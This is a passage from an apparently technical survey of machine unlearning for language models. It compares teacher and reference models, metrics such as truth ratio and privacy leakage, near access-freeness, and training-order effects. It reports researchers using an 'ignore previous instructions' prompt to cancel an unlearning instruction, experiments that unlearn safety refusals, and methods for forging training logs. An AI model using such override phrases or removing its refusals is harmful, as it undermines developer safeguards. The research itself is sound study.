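Dine and Furon show that datamodel matching (DMM) is a special case of the formula. Let the full proxy be the datamodel's prediction for a model trained on everything, and the clean proxy its prediction for a model trained on the retain set. The two differ only by the forget examples' coefficients:

log p_clean − log p_full = −[sum over forget examples i of β_i(x)] + constant

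Adding this to the original model's logits gives DMM's target h(x), so DMM has η = 1. Georgiev and colleagues got slightly better results by multiplying the coefficients by 0.9, which is the same as setting η = 0.9.

Inaccurate datamodels undercorrect, as weak small models do. Dine and Furon showed this on the aeroplanes with a simpler classifier, whose retrained version had 51.6% accuracy on the forget set.

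| Models used to fit the datamodel | η | Accuracy on forgotten aeroplanes (%) | Divergence, forget set (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, on random halves of the data | 1 | 98.8 | 5.44 |
| 200, with whole subclasses left out | 1 | 48.6 | 0.13 |
| 200, with whole subclasses left out | 0.94 (η_max) | 55.9 | 0.14 |
| 200, same but with training stopped early | 1 | 94.3 | 2.69 |
| 200, same but with training stopped early | 2.38 (η_max) | 54.7 | 0.33 |

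Unlearning with the standard datamodel barely removed anything. A random half of the data nearly always contains about half of the aeroplanes, so training runs on random halves give little information about a model trained without any. Leaving out whole subclasses at a time, such as all the aeroplanes, fixed this. With accurate datamodels, η = 1 was already a good choice. With models stopped at 80% training accuracy, η = 1 left most of the knowledge in place, and using η_max corrected most of the shortfall.

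A larger strength could lower accuracy too far. For a slightly more complex classifier, η_max lowered it from 88.1% to 41.6%, well below the retrained model's 59.1%, although the divergence still fell from 0.84 to 0.35 nats.

The formula also covers UCD and ULD, with tokens in place of classes, but Dine and Furon did not test η_max on language models.

### Models from other families

A developer without a clean small model from the same family might use another company's model. That model is a clean reference only if its own training data lacked the forget content, which is hard to guarantee for anything widely available online. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out a benchmark based on the *Harry Potter* books because they could not obtain a clean Llama 2 model for it without training one from scratch. TOFU avoids this problem because its questions are about invented authors, so it can make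 clean references look easier to find than they are.

Suppose the model assumed to be clean was in fact trained on text about the person in the birthplace example, and gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. With direct matching, the student would learn to give Leeds 40%. With difference matching at η = 1, it would still give Leeds about 80%, because the two small models' probabilities now differ so little.

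Both small models should come from the same family, even if the large model comes from another. If p_clean and p_full come from different families, their difference includes everything that distinguishes those families, such as writing style and general knowledge, so the errors no longer cancel.

Model families also split text into different tokens. One model may have a single token for "Leeds", while another builds the word from "Le" and "eds". The second model's probability for "Le" also includes cases where the next word is "Leicester", so the two models' next-token probabilities can't be compared directly. UCD requires matching tokenisers, and ULD avoids the problem by building its assistant from the original model.

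In *Cross-model Control*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) match each token of the large model to one in the small model's vocabulary. They consider the small model's tokens that begin with the large model's token or form its beginning, and choose the one that needs the fewest letter changes. This pairs "ultimate" with "ultimately", whereas counting letter changes alone can pair it with "estimate". If the small model's vocabulary lacks a language altogether, tokens in that language receive no correction.

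The case for sharing a correction between model families is that fine-tuning changes their models in similar ways. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on the same instruction-following data and measured the distance between the resulting changes in their outputs. For the 7-billion-parameter models, the distance was 1.0, compared with 4.8 when one of them was trained on mathematics problems instead. But models of different sizes may learn to follow instructions in similar ways and still differ in how many facts they memorise.

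Their experiments also show that a very small model can steer a large one, but a correction learned separately by a pair of very small models may be too weak or wrong. On an instruction-following test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model won 11.6% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model. Adding the difference between two separately trained 110-million-parameter models lowered its win rate to 8.6%. Adding a single 110-million-parameter model raised it to 49.8% when the small model had been trained alongside a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, with the loss applied to their combined output.

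For unlearning, Wu and colleagues trained the 110-million-parameter model in the same way, alongside a Llama 2 model that knew the TOFU authors. They used gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, then transferred the small model to Mistral. The overlap with correct answers fell from 100% to 0% on forgotten authors and from 100% to 99% on retained ones, but it also fell from 84% to 73% on real authors.

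The correction transferred between model families, but it did not come from a clean reference, and Wu and colleagues did not compare the result with a retrained model. The overlap on forgotten authors also fell to 0% when they used the small model to correct the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Huang and colleagues had measured 38.9% for a retrained model of that size on the same benchmark, so the transferred correction probably reduced the overlap too much.

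## Can a language model be turned into its own reference?

Models that never saw a widely published text are hard to find, and training one takes extra work, so several methods build the teacher from the original model. ReGUn did this for images by running the original model only on photographs it had never trained on. The methods for language models run the original model on the forget prompts, where it would normally give the memorised answer, so they have to alter it first. Some add an instruction to the prompt, while others edit the output probabilities or change the calculation inside the network. All these teachers still contain the knowledge the student is supposed to lose.

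### A teacher instructed to act ignorant

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) uses the original model as a teacher by putting an instruction in front of each question. For the *Harry Potter* books, the instruction is to answer "as if you never knew about it". The student, a copy of the same model, receives only the question and learns to respond as the teacher does. This requires neither correct answers nor written refusals. The training data was 100 questions about the books and 100 unrelated ones, about 2,200 tokens in total, compared with 1.4 million in the books.

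The loss compares the two models' logits at the first token of the answer only:

L(θ) = average over questions x of [sum over the teacher's top K tokens t of H(z_θ(t | x) − z_orig(t | instruction, x))]

Here z is a logit, K is 1,000, and H is the Huber loss, which limits the influence of a few very large differences. The same loss applies to the unrelated questions, because the instruction should barely change the teacher's answers to them.

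The table shows results for a Llama model with three billion parameters. The first three scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | 100 forget questions | 500 forget questions | Retained questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1 | 40.0 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Original with the instruction | 2.2 | 4.5 | 80.1 | 61.5 |
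| DUET, first token | 4.3 | 6.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
| DUET, whole response | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.3 | 55.9 |
| Fine-tuning on written refusals | 31.0 | 37.8 | 75.3 | 60.5 |

Training on the first three tokens or the whole response lowered the forget scores further only at learning rates that badly damaged general knowledge. Zhong and colleagues explain that the first token largely determines the direction of the rest of the answer. After training, the most likely first tokens are words such as "None" and "Unfortunately" instead of names from the books. But the loss does not directly change what the model writes after a different opening.

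An instruction in the prompt is easy to cancel. When the researchers told both models to ignore previous instructions, the instructed teacher's score on the 500 questions rose from 4.5 to 37.6, while the student's rose only from 6.0 to 7.3. The student had no instruction to ignore, so this result shows that its new behaviour is in its weights, though not that the knowledge has gone from them.

### Subtracting what extra training adds

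Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024), in *RKLD*, build a teacher by editing the original model's logits. They train a copy of the original further on the forget set and treat any token whose logit rises as part of the memory. The teacher's logits are

z_teacher(t) = z_orig(t) − α · max(0, z_strong(t) − z_orig(t))

where z_strong comes from the further-trained copy and α is 8. In the birthplace example, suppose the extra training raises the logit for Leeds by 0.5 and no others. The teacher lowers it by 4, which gives Leeds 14%, London 69% and York 17%.

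This is close to difference matching, with the further-trained copy as p_full and the original model in place of p_clean. Since the original isn't clean, the difference contains only what further training adds. If the original already predicts Leeds so strongly that further training raises its logit by just 0.1, the teacher still gives Leeds 80%. Wang and colleagues found that the teacher performed poorly, especially on reworded forget questions, but students trained on it did much better.

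They chose reverse KL because of how the teacher gets its probabilities. Lowering the probability of Leeds raises London's when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, so the 69% for London is weak evidence of how a clean model would answer. Forward KL would mainly train the student to copy such probabilities, whereas reverse KL penalises the student most heavily for still favouring a memorised answer.

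The researchers compared the two directions on TOFU's invented authors, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They used a statistical test to compare each student with a retrained model, and a p-value below 0.05 means the test detected a difference.

| Authors forgotten | p-value, reverse KL | p-value, forward KL | Probability of correct answer, reverse (%) | Probability of correct answer, forward (%) |
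|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.48 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.00003 | 2.8 | 17.4 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.00000001 | 3.8 | 25.7 |

The advantage of reverse KL is large, but the researchers, like Ji and colleagues, reported the epoch that scored best on the test. The students also lost retained knowledge. When the student forgot 5% of the authors without using the retain set, its answers about retained authors had a 48% overlap with the correct answers. Ji and colleagues had measured 98% for an original model of the same size. Adding a KL term on the retain set raised the student's overlap to 65%.

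### Lowering only the memorised token

A simpler approach treats the next token of the forget text as the memory, so it needs no further-trained copy. *UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a constant γ from that token's logit at every position and leaves the other logits alone, aiming for the student to produce the original model's second choice. With γ = 4.4, the target for Leeds is 10%, the same as the reference's. But the same γ can overshoot when the original model's probability is lower. If the original had given Leeds only 60%, the target would be 2%.

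*Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) avoids the constant by setting the token's probability to one divided by the vocabulary size, or about 0.003% for Llama 2's 32,000 tokens. It uses reverse KL and recomputes the target from the student's own outputs at every step. A student that reached this target would suppress the answer too much wherever a clean model gives it a substantial probability.

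Both methods also lower the probability of words such as "the", which any model would predict. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) lowers the memorised token's probability only where the original model gave it a relatively low probability, normally at half of the positions. Those positions tend to hold names and dates, while the rest hold grammar and common phrases. The target gives the memorised token zero probability at the chosen positions and copies the original model's probabilities elsewhere. This copying takes the place of a retain set. Lowering the token's probability at every position, as UNDIAL does, gave a worse balance between forgetting and general ability. To make the model forget paraphrases too, a variant of SHRED also removes the most likely alternatives, which together with the memorised token usually hold about 90% of the probability.

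The table shows the targets for the birthplace example.

| Distribution | Leeds | London | York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| RKLD, Leeds logit lowered by 4 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 4.4 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Unilogit, 32,000 tokens | 0.00003 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| SHRED | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Like ULD, all four targets keep the original model's ratio of London to York, which is twice the reference's. Vasilev and colleagues defend keeping the original's proportions by arguing that the forget set is small and resembles the retain set, so the original and retrained models should be close. This is plausible for ordinary words but less so for the memorised facts, because learning where someone was born can also change the probabilities of other places.

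They tested the assumption by measuring KL divergence from a retrained model on 100 forget samples of BBC news. UNDIAL's targets were no closer to the retrained model than the original model's outputs were, at any strength they tried. In the birthplace example, UNDIAL's target is much closer, at 0.04 nats against 1.80 for the original model's output. But a retrained model would also predict most words in a news article, so lowering their probabilities moves the target away from the retrained model. Unilogit's targets became more accurate during training, and its final outputs were closer to the retrained model's than those of UNDIAL or NPO.

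Dong and colleagues had tracked the same kind of divergence during training. With UNDIAL, it settled at a steady value, whereas gradient ascent and NPO eventually ruined the model. A fixed target therefore prevents collapse, but training can still settle far from the retrained model.

### Blurring the teacher's attention

Attention sets how much each earlier token influences the current one. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns the original model into a teacher by dividing its attention scores by a temperature τ above 1 before converting them to weights. At τ = 2.3, a value used on TOFU, weights of 90%, 8% and 2% on three earlier tokens become 65%, 23% and 12%. The student is trained to match the teacher's outputs on the forget set using forward KL, with a separate loss on the retain set.

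The method assumes that a model needs more precise attention to produce facts than to produce grammar. Zare Zade and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the words in TOFU answers into factual and grammatical words. As the temperature rose, the teacher's loss increased much more on the factual words than on the grammatical ones. At very high temperatures, the teacher's output became incoherent, so the temperature has to be tuned. Blurring only layers 6 to 8 worked nearly as well as blurring all layers.

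Three of the papers compare their methods with a retrained model on the BBC articles, using Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. The privacy score in the table compares the results of a membership inference attack on each model with the results of the same attack on the retrained model. A negative score means that the forgotten articles still look like training data, and a positive score means that they look less familiar than text the model never saw.

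| Model | Repeating forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 | 0 |
| UNDIAL, low learning rate | 42.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | −99.8 |
| UNDIAL, high learning rate | 22.6 | 25.9 | 30.8 | −98.1 |
| Unilogit | 39.4 | 52.4 | 50.9 | −99.8 |
| SHRED | 20.2 | – | 38.9 | −12.2 |
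| Attention smoothing | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 59.6 |

The first five rows come from Vasilev and colleagues, and the other papers' scores for the retrained model differ from theirs by less than four points. No method matches retraining on every measure. Attention smoothing makes the model repeat the articles less than the retrained model does, but leaves it better at answering questions about them. SHRED comes closest on repetition and privacy, but the model loses considerable knowledge it was meant to keep. The attack works about as well after Unilogit as it did before unlearning, even though the outputs have moved closer to the retrained model's.

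On TOFU, SHRED's overall score for retained and general knowledge was 0.66, slightly above the retrained model's 0.61. But the SHRED model gave correct answers about retained authors a probability of 0.74, compared with 0.99 for the retrained model, and correct answers about real authors 0.25, compared with 0.07. Hu and colleagues see the higher probability for real authors as recovered knowledge, since learning about the invented authors had crowded out facts about real ones. Users may welcome that, but it still makes the model differ from the retrained one.

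### Refusals, vague answers and second choices

DUET mostly teaches the student to begin with a refusal or an admission of ignorance. Zhong and colleagues chose this because it can be better for users than a false answer. But it matches a retrained model only if that model would also decline. A model fine-tuned to answer every question about TOFU's fictional authors tends to invent something when asked about an unfamiliar author, whereas an assistant trained to admit ignorance might not.

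The usual scores cannot distinguish refusal from ignorance, because both avoid the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues also tried a teacher that was told not to answer questions about *Harry Potter*. Its student scored 5.0 on the 100 forget questions, close to the 4.3 scored by the student whose teacher was told to act ignorant. For hazardous biology and cybersecurity, they explicitly instructed the teacher to refuse. They did not compare any of these students with a retrained model, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model that refuses has lost the knowledge.

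The teacher may even need some of that knowledge to refuse. If a question describes a character without naming the books, the teacher has to recognise the subject before it can decline. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a model trained to say "I don't know" declined to name the birthplace of an invented author, Hina Ameen. But when they gave it the start of a sentence about her birthplace, its most likely continuation was Karachi, the correct answer.

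A blurred teacher gives vaguer answers, but it also processes the prompt less precisely. A clean model would still use everything in the prompt, including any hint in the author's name, so its uncertainty would have a different pattern.

Second choices look the most natural, but they can carry traces of the forgotten fact. The RKLD student gave Lahore as Ameen's birthplace, and its five most likely completions were all Pakistani cities other than Karachi. A clean model might have favored Pakistan because her name is common among South Asian Muslims. Or the original model may have ranked those cities highly because it had learned that she came from Karachi. Wang and colleagues do not report the retrained model's answer, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

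For another invented author, the forget set gives the birth date as June 9, 1951. Hu and colleagues report that the retrained model answered August 12, 1971, and SHRED's student answered March 25, 1951. They count the date as forgotten because the student's answer is wrong, although the year is correct.

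## Which model without the forget data is the right one to match?

SHRED's student gave the correct birth year for an author it had unlearned. That is a failure only if the reference model would not also give the correct year, which depends on which examples the developer left out of its training data. If a person asks a company to delete their records, the developer can leave out only those records, but the retrained model may still infer a lot from other people's records. To remove all information about a subject, the developer has to leave out every example that contains any, including examples that nobody has identified.

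### One person or a whole subject

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that the name "unlearning" is used for two separate problems. The paper bases the distinction on the difference between training, which fits a model to a finite set of examples, and learning, which carries over to new ones. In untraining, the reference is A(D∖S), a model trained on everything except the forget set S. In unlearning, as the paper defines it, the target is a concept or behaviour, and the reference is A(D∖S_full), where S_full is the set of all training examples of that target. The unlearning algorithm still receives only S, a representative sample of S_full, so it has to generalise to the rest.

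Suppose the training data includes three articles about the person in the birthplace example and forty about the rest of her family, one of which says her brother was born in Leeds. A model trained without the three articles can infer that she was probably born there too, but a model trained without any of the 43 cannot. The table shows invented probabilities for her birthplace.

| Model | Leeds | London | York |
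|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Trained without the articles about her | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Trained without any articles about the family | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If she asked for her own records to be deleted, the second row is the right target. The forward divergence from this reference is 0.31 nats to the original model and 0.76 nats to a student that perfectly matched the third row, so by this standard that student would be worse than leaving the model alone. But if the aim was to remove the whole family, a student that matched the second row would still give Leeds as the most likely answer and retain the brother's birthplace.

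Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorisation score to measure how much a training example i, with input x_i and label y_i, affects the model's prediction for that same example:

mem(i) = Pr[a model trained on D predicts y_i for x_i] − Pr[a model trained on D∖{i} predicts y_i for x_i]

A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" scores highly, because a model predicts "chair" only if it trained on that photograph. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to zero. If every example in the forget set has little influence on the model's predictions, untraining them correctly leaves the model almost unchanged, but removing the concept of a cat using the same photographs would require a large change.

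The two problems also need different tests. A membership inference attack's failure to detect the three articles is good evidence of untraining, but the model may still contain all the information in the other forty. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods that worked when the forget set held all the corrupted examples failed badly when it held only some of them. They attribute this to using untraining methods on a problem that requires generalisation.

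The broader reference is harder to define. A few examples don't determine a concept. Articles about a violinist from Leeds could represent the violinist, her family, violinists in general or people from Leeds. Developers of large language models often don't know which training examples produced a behaviour, and the forget set they use may not come from the training data. Very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may have no natural set of examples to leave out, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such abilities from their definition.

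### Stating where the reference came from

*Position*, whose full title adds that the term "machine unlearning" is overused for language models, makes a similar distinction but applies the term to the opposite category. It reserves "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified set of training examples, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. It would use terms such as suppression, editing or alignment for removing knowledge or behaviour that a policy defines. Someone told to make a model forget Stephen King, for example, has to decide whether that covers his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations, because the training data doesn't determine the answer.

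The two papers disagree less than their terms suggest. Both would use the same reference model once someone had listed every example in S_full and made those examples the forget set. They differ mainly over cases where nobody can list them all.

*Position* asks researchers who claim unlearning to report a reference model "with provenance", meaning an account of how they obtained it. Ideally this is a model retrained without the forget set, with the same settings as the original. If that is too expensive, the paper accepts the best available substitute, as long as researchers say what it approximates and what it does not. It gives three examples:

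- **A retrained stage:** if the forget data appeared only in fine-tuning, researchers can repeat that stage without it.
- **An earlier checkpoint:** a copy of the model from before it learned the forget data. This copy also lacks whatever the retain set taught it afterwards.
- **A smaller study:** retraining at a scale the researchers can afford, which leaves open whether a large model would behave in the same way.

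By this standard, the altered teachers that DUET, RKLD and UNDIAL use may be useful training targets, but if an unlearned model closely matches one of them, that is not evidence that it matches a model that never saw the forget data.

Stating the reference also determines which abilities unlearning should remove. *Position* imagines a developer who trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and then has to unlearn them. The unlearned model should have the same abilities as a model retrained without the traces. If the traces made the original model better at mathematics in general, the unlearned model should lose that improvement as well as the ability to answer the questions in the dataset. To check this, researchers would need to test both the unlearned model and the reference on new mathematics problems, since a low score from the unlearned model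 alone would not show whether it had lost too much.

One objection is that people may not want what retraining produces. A retrained model may invent an answer, or give the correct one because the retain set also contains the fact. *Position* accepts both outcomes as consequences of the definition and treats a requirement to abstain as a separate policy. This is consistent, but even a perfect match may not satisfy someone who wants the model never to state a fact.

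### The copyright version

Copyright law leads to a one-sided version of the comparison. To prove infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar, so two poets who independently write the same poem do not infringe each other's copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) turned this test into a condition on a model's outputs called near access-freeness.

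For each copyrighted work C in the training data, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y that p can produce,

log₂(p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)) ≤ k

No output is therefore more than 2^k times as likely under p as under the safe model, which never had access to the work. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, such as everything substantially similar to C. If the safe model would produce something in that group once in a trillion attempts and k is 10, p produces one at most about once in a billion. Vyas and colleagues also allow a weaker version that limits the average log ratio over p's outputs, which is the reverse KL divergence in bits.

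Suppose the safe model gives Leeds, London and York probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. The original model makes Leeds nine times as likely, so it needs a k of about 3.2. The overshooting model from the earlier example, which gives Leeds 0.0001, needs a k of only 0.15, because it makes no answer more than 1.11 times as likely as the safe model does. Near access-freeness therefore permits overshooting. This suits copyright, since a model does not infringe by being unusually unlikely to reproduce a book, but near access-freeness would be a poor test of privacy.

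The safe model's training data must exclude every example that gives access to the work, including other copies and long quotations. It can include examples that discuss the same ideas, which copyright does not protect. Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues divide the data into two parts, with each work in only one part, and train one model on each part. At least one of the two models is then safe for any given work. Their algorithm combines the two into a single model whose k on each prompt depends on how much the two models agree. If half of their probability overlaps, k is at most 1.

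The condition covers only outputs, and Vyas and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy it while storing its entire training set in its weights.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy the condition and still let a user copy the training data word for word. The limit applies to each answer separately, so a user can collect a little information from each of many answers. For example, suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, and k is 0.1. The other model can then answer "heads" up to 53.6% of the time. It could favour heads on the hundredth prompt if the hundredth bit of the training data is a one, and tails if it is a zero. A user who repeats every prompt often enough can reconstruct all the data. Cohen proves that such a model exists for any k above zero, although a smaller k requires more prompts.

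The proof shows that a small divergence on every prompt does not guarantee a small difference over a long conversation. The model in the proof would have to be built deliberately, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many practical settings. Cohen's alternative also uses a model trained without the work, but compares what users finally produce after any number of prompts. It requires that a user who would be very unlikely to copy the work with the clean model's help is also unlikely to copy it with the real model.

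### More than one clean model

Even for a given forget set, there is more than one possible model to match, because retraining a neural network twice gives two different models. A student that copies one retrained network also copies whatever that network learned by chance, such as a slight preference for York over London. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference distribution "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest that an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several retrained models, would also work.

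Kurmanji and colleagues report the related objection that retraining with different settings can produce a different distribution of models. A test based on one set of retrained models could therefore penalise an unlearned model that closely matches another set, even though neither set saw the forget data. To interpret a distance from the reference model, a reader needs to know how the researchers trained that model and how far apart two models trained without the forget data usually are.

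Thudi and colleagues argue that different data can produce nearly identical weights. This raises a different problem, because their argument concerns a model that did learn from the forget data. Its developer claims to have retrained it and submits a false training log as proof, which they call forging. The log contains saved copies of the weights and the batch of examples used to get from each copy to the next. An inspector repeats some of the steps and checks that the weights agree, allowing a small error because rounding differs between computers. The forger only has to replace the batches that contain forget data.

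Large batches make forging easier. If σ² is the total variance of the updates from individual examples, the average over a batch of b examples lies within ε of the overall mean with probability at least

1 − σ² / (b · ε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 90% for a batch of 1,000 and 99% for a batch of 10,000. Two large batches from the same source therefore usually produce similar steps. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They drew many random batches without the deleted image and kept the one whose step came closest to the logged one. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged step differed from the logged one by about 10⁻⁶.

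An inspector has to judge whether that is small by comparing it with ordinary rounding error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, 2024) measured rounding errors by honestly repeating training steps on several kinds of network, including transformers. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who set a strict enough limit would detect them.

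*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that forgeries become rare as the error limit, ε, gets stricter. Under fairly general conditions, the volume of data points that can imitate a given gradient to within ε is at most proportional to ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, a limit ten times as strict makes this bound ten billion times smaller. A forger would need very unusual data, which an inspector might notice.

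These results are compatible with the original argument because forging gets easier as batches grow and harder as the error limit tightens. A carefully checked log can therefore be useful evidence of how a reference model was trained, although the weights alone are not.

### The order of training

Language models are usually trained in several stages, such as learning to follow instructions and then learning to refuse dangerous requests. Two models trained on the same data in different orders can behave differently. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether an unlearning method that ignores this order can still make both behave like models retrained without the forget data. They studied methods that use only gradients computed on the forget set, including gradient ascent and NPO.

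Their theorem concerns linear regression with enough weights to fit the data in many ways. Two models learn from datasets A and B, one in the order A, B and the other in the order B, A. Each stage penalises moving far from the previous weights, so the two models end up with different weights. Both then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights before unlearning, the difference after t steps is

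Δ_t = (I + M)^t · Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) · XᵀX

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, and each row of X contains the features of one forget example. In the directions that the forget examples span, every step increases the difference. After enough steps, the average squared difference between the models' predictions on test examples is at least c · (1 + ρ)^(2t), where c and ρ are positive constants. With ρ = 0.05, fifty more steps multiply this lower bound by about 130. Eventually the two models are too far apart for both to be close to the same retrained model.

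Giving each model its own reference, retrained in the same order as the original, would not help gradient ascent in the long run, because the two references would stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned models kept separating. Gradient ascent eventually ruins a model anyway, so the more practical question is whether training order matters within the first few steps.

Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. They then used the same method to remove the refusals from every model. The table shows how far the average log-probability of refusal phrases fell after one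 pass of gradient ascent, so a higher number means more forgetting.

| Position of refusals in training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

Unlearning used a lower learning rate for the two largest models, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others. Within each column, forgetting was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the refusal phrases even became more likely. The researchers call this the recency effect. They also found it with NPO and a simplified version of NPO, with one exception among the smaller models.

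The order also affected abilities the models were supposed to keep. Yu and colleagues measured how much unlearning changed accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. With gradient ascent, this change differed by 24 percentage points between the best and worst orders for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and by 28 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers did not retrain any model without the refusals, so they could not measure which order brought a model closest to its reference.

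A smaller experiment connects this to the difference between untraining and unlearning. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model two phrasings of the same unsafe answers, as well as refusals, in six orders, then used gradient ascent to remove only one of the phrasings. The other phrasing also became less likely than the refusal in two of the orders, but not in the other four. Whether the removal generalised beyond the forget examples therefore depended on the training order as well as on the method.

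Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method cannot always match retraining if it ignores the order of training and uses only gradients from the forget set. They prove this for gradient ascent in a linear model and rely on experiments for the wider claim. They exclude methods that use the retain set, prepare for unlearning during training, or have formal guarantees under stronger assumptions.

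The result does not directly rule out matching a supplied reference, because the reference's outputs contain information that the forget set alone does not. In the same linear model, suppose both students instead train on a reference's outputs for the forget examples, using squared error. The difference between their weights is then

Δ_t = (I − M)^t · Δ₀

With a small enough step size, the difference between the two students now shrinks to zero in the directions that the forget examples span. In all other directions, the difference created by the order of training does not change, so both students can match the reference on every forget example and still give different outputs on other inputs. Adding retained examples, as oracle matching does, removes more of the difference. A teacher made from the original model helps less, because the order of training also affected the teacher.

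## Does a match on the tested prompts show that the knowledge is gone?

A match on the forget prompts is weak evidence of how a language model will respond to other prompts, because users can ask for the same fact in many more ways than any test covers. In several studies, unlearned models that looked close to a retrained model on familiar wording still gave the forgotten answers a high probability when researchers changed the wording, script or language.

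### How benchmarks score the match

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) score forgetting on *TOFU*, the set of questions about invented authors, using the truth ratio. For each forget question, they divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, after adjusting for length. They then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of a model trained only on the retain set, and call the p-value "forget quality". A high value means the test did not detect a difference between the two models' truth ratios.

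MUSE, the benchmark behind the BBC news results, scores privacy leakage with a membership inference attack. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, run the attack on forgotten articles and on unseen ones from the same source, and compute

privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Here AUC is the chance that a random forgotten article looks less familiar to the model than a random unseen one. This is the privacy score in the earlier table of BBC results, where a positive value is a sign of overshooting.

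Both kinds of score can detect knowledge that a model learned in the ordinary way. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, trained 30 small Llama models on TOFU's forget facts in various formats and 30 on similar data without those facts. Given a random model from each group, the truth ratio ranked the two correctly 95% of the time, the best result of the 12 measures they tested. Most membership attacks were correct 92% or 93% of the time. The probability of the reworded answer alone was correct only 71% of the time, so comparing it with wrong answers helps a lot.

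An unlearned model is a harder case because training may have changed its answers only to prompts similar to those in the forget set. Maini and colleagues warned of this. Their truth ratio uses a reworded answer but keeps the original question.

The result also depends on which wording of the answers is tested. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 1% of the authors. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so zero is ideal. It improved from −20.73 to −5.03 when they tested reworded answers, but it was −31.05 with the original answers, and the model still repeated forgotten answers word for word. A score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model never passed the test, but someone comparing methods by their scores would have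 seen a large improvement.

Cho and colleagues propose sampling 100 answers to each forget question from both models and checking how probable each model finds the other's answers. This estimates the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences. All five methods they tested produced models that were farther from a clean model than clean models with different random seeds were from each other. The table shows why for one question, about the profession of an invented author's father. Losses are in nats, and a lower loss means a more probable answer.

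| Answer | Clean model A | Clean model B | Clean model C | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 25.1 | 1856 |
| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 29.9 | 2112 |
| A professional photographer | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 25.5 | 1744 |
| An accountant | 4.1 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 25.2 | 1608 |

The three clean models' predictions about the videographer differ considerably, but all three give these answers a reasonable probability, while the unlearned models give every one of them almost none. This measure covers many more answers than the truth ratio does, but it still uses only the questions in the forget set.

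### A controlled test with invented facts

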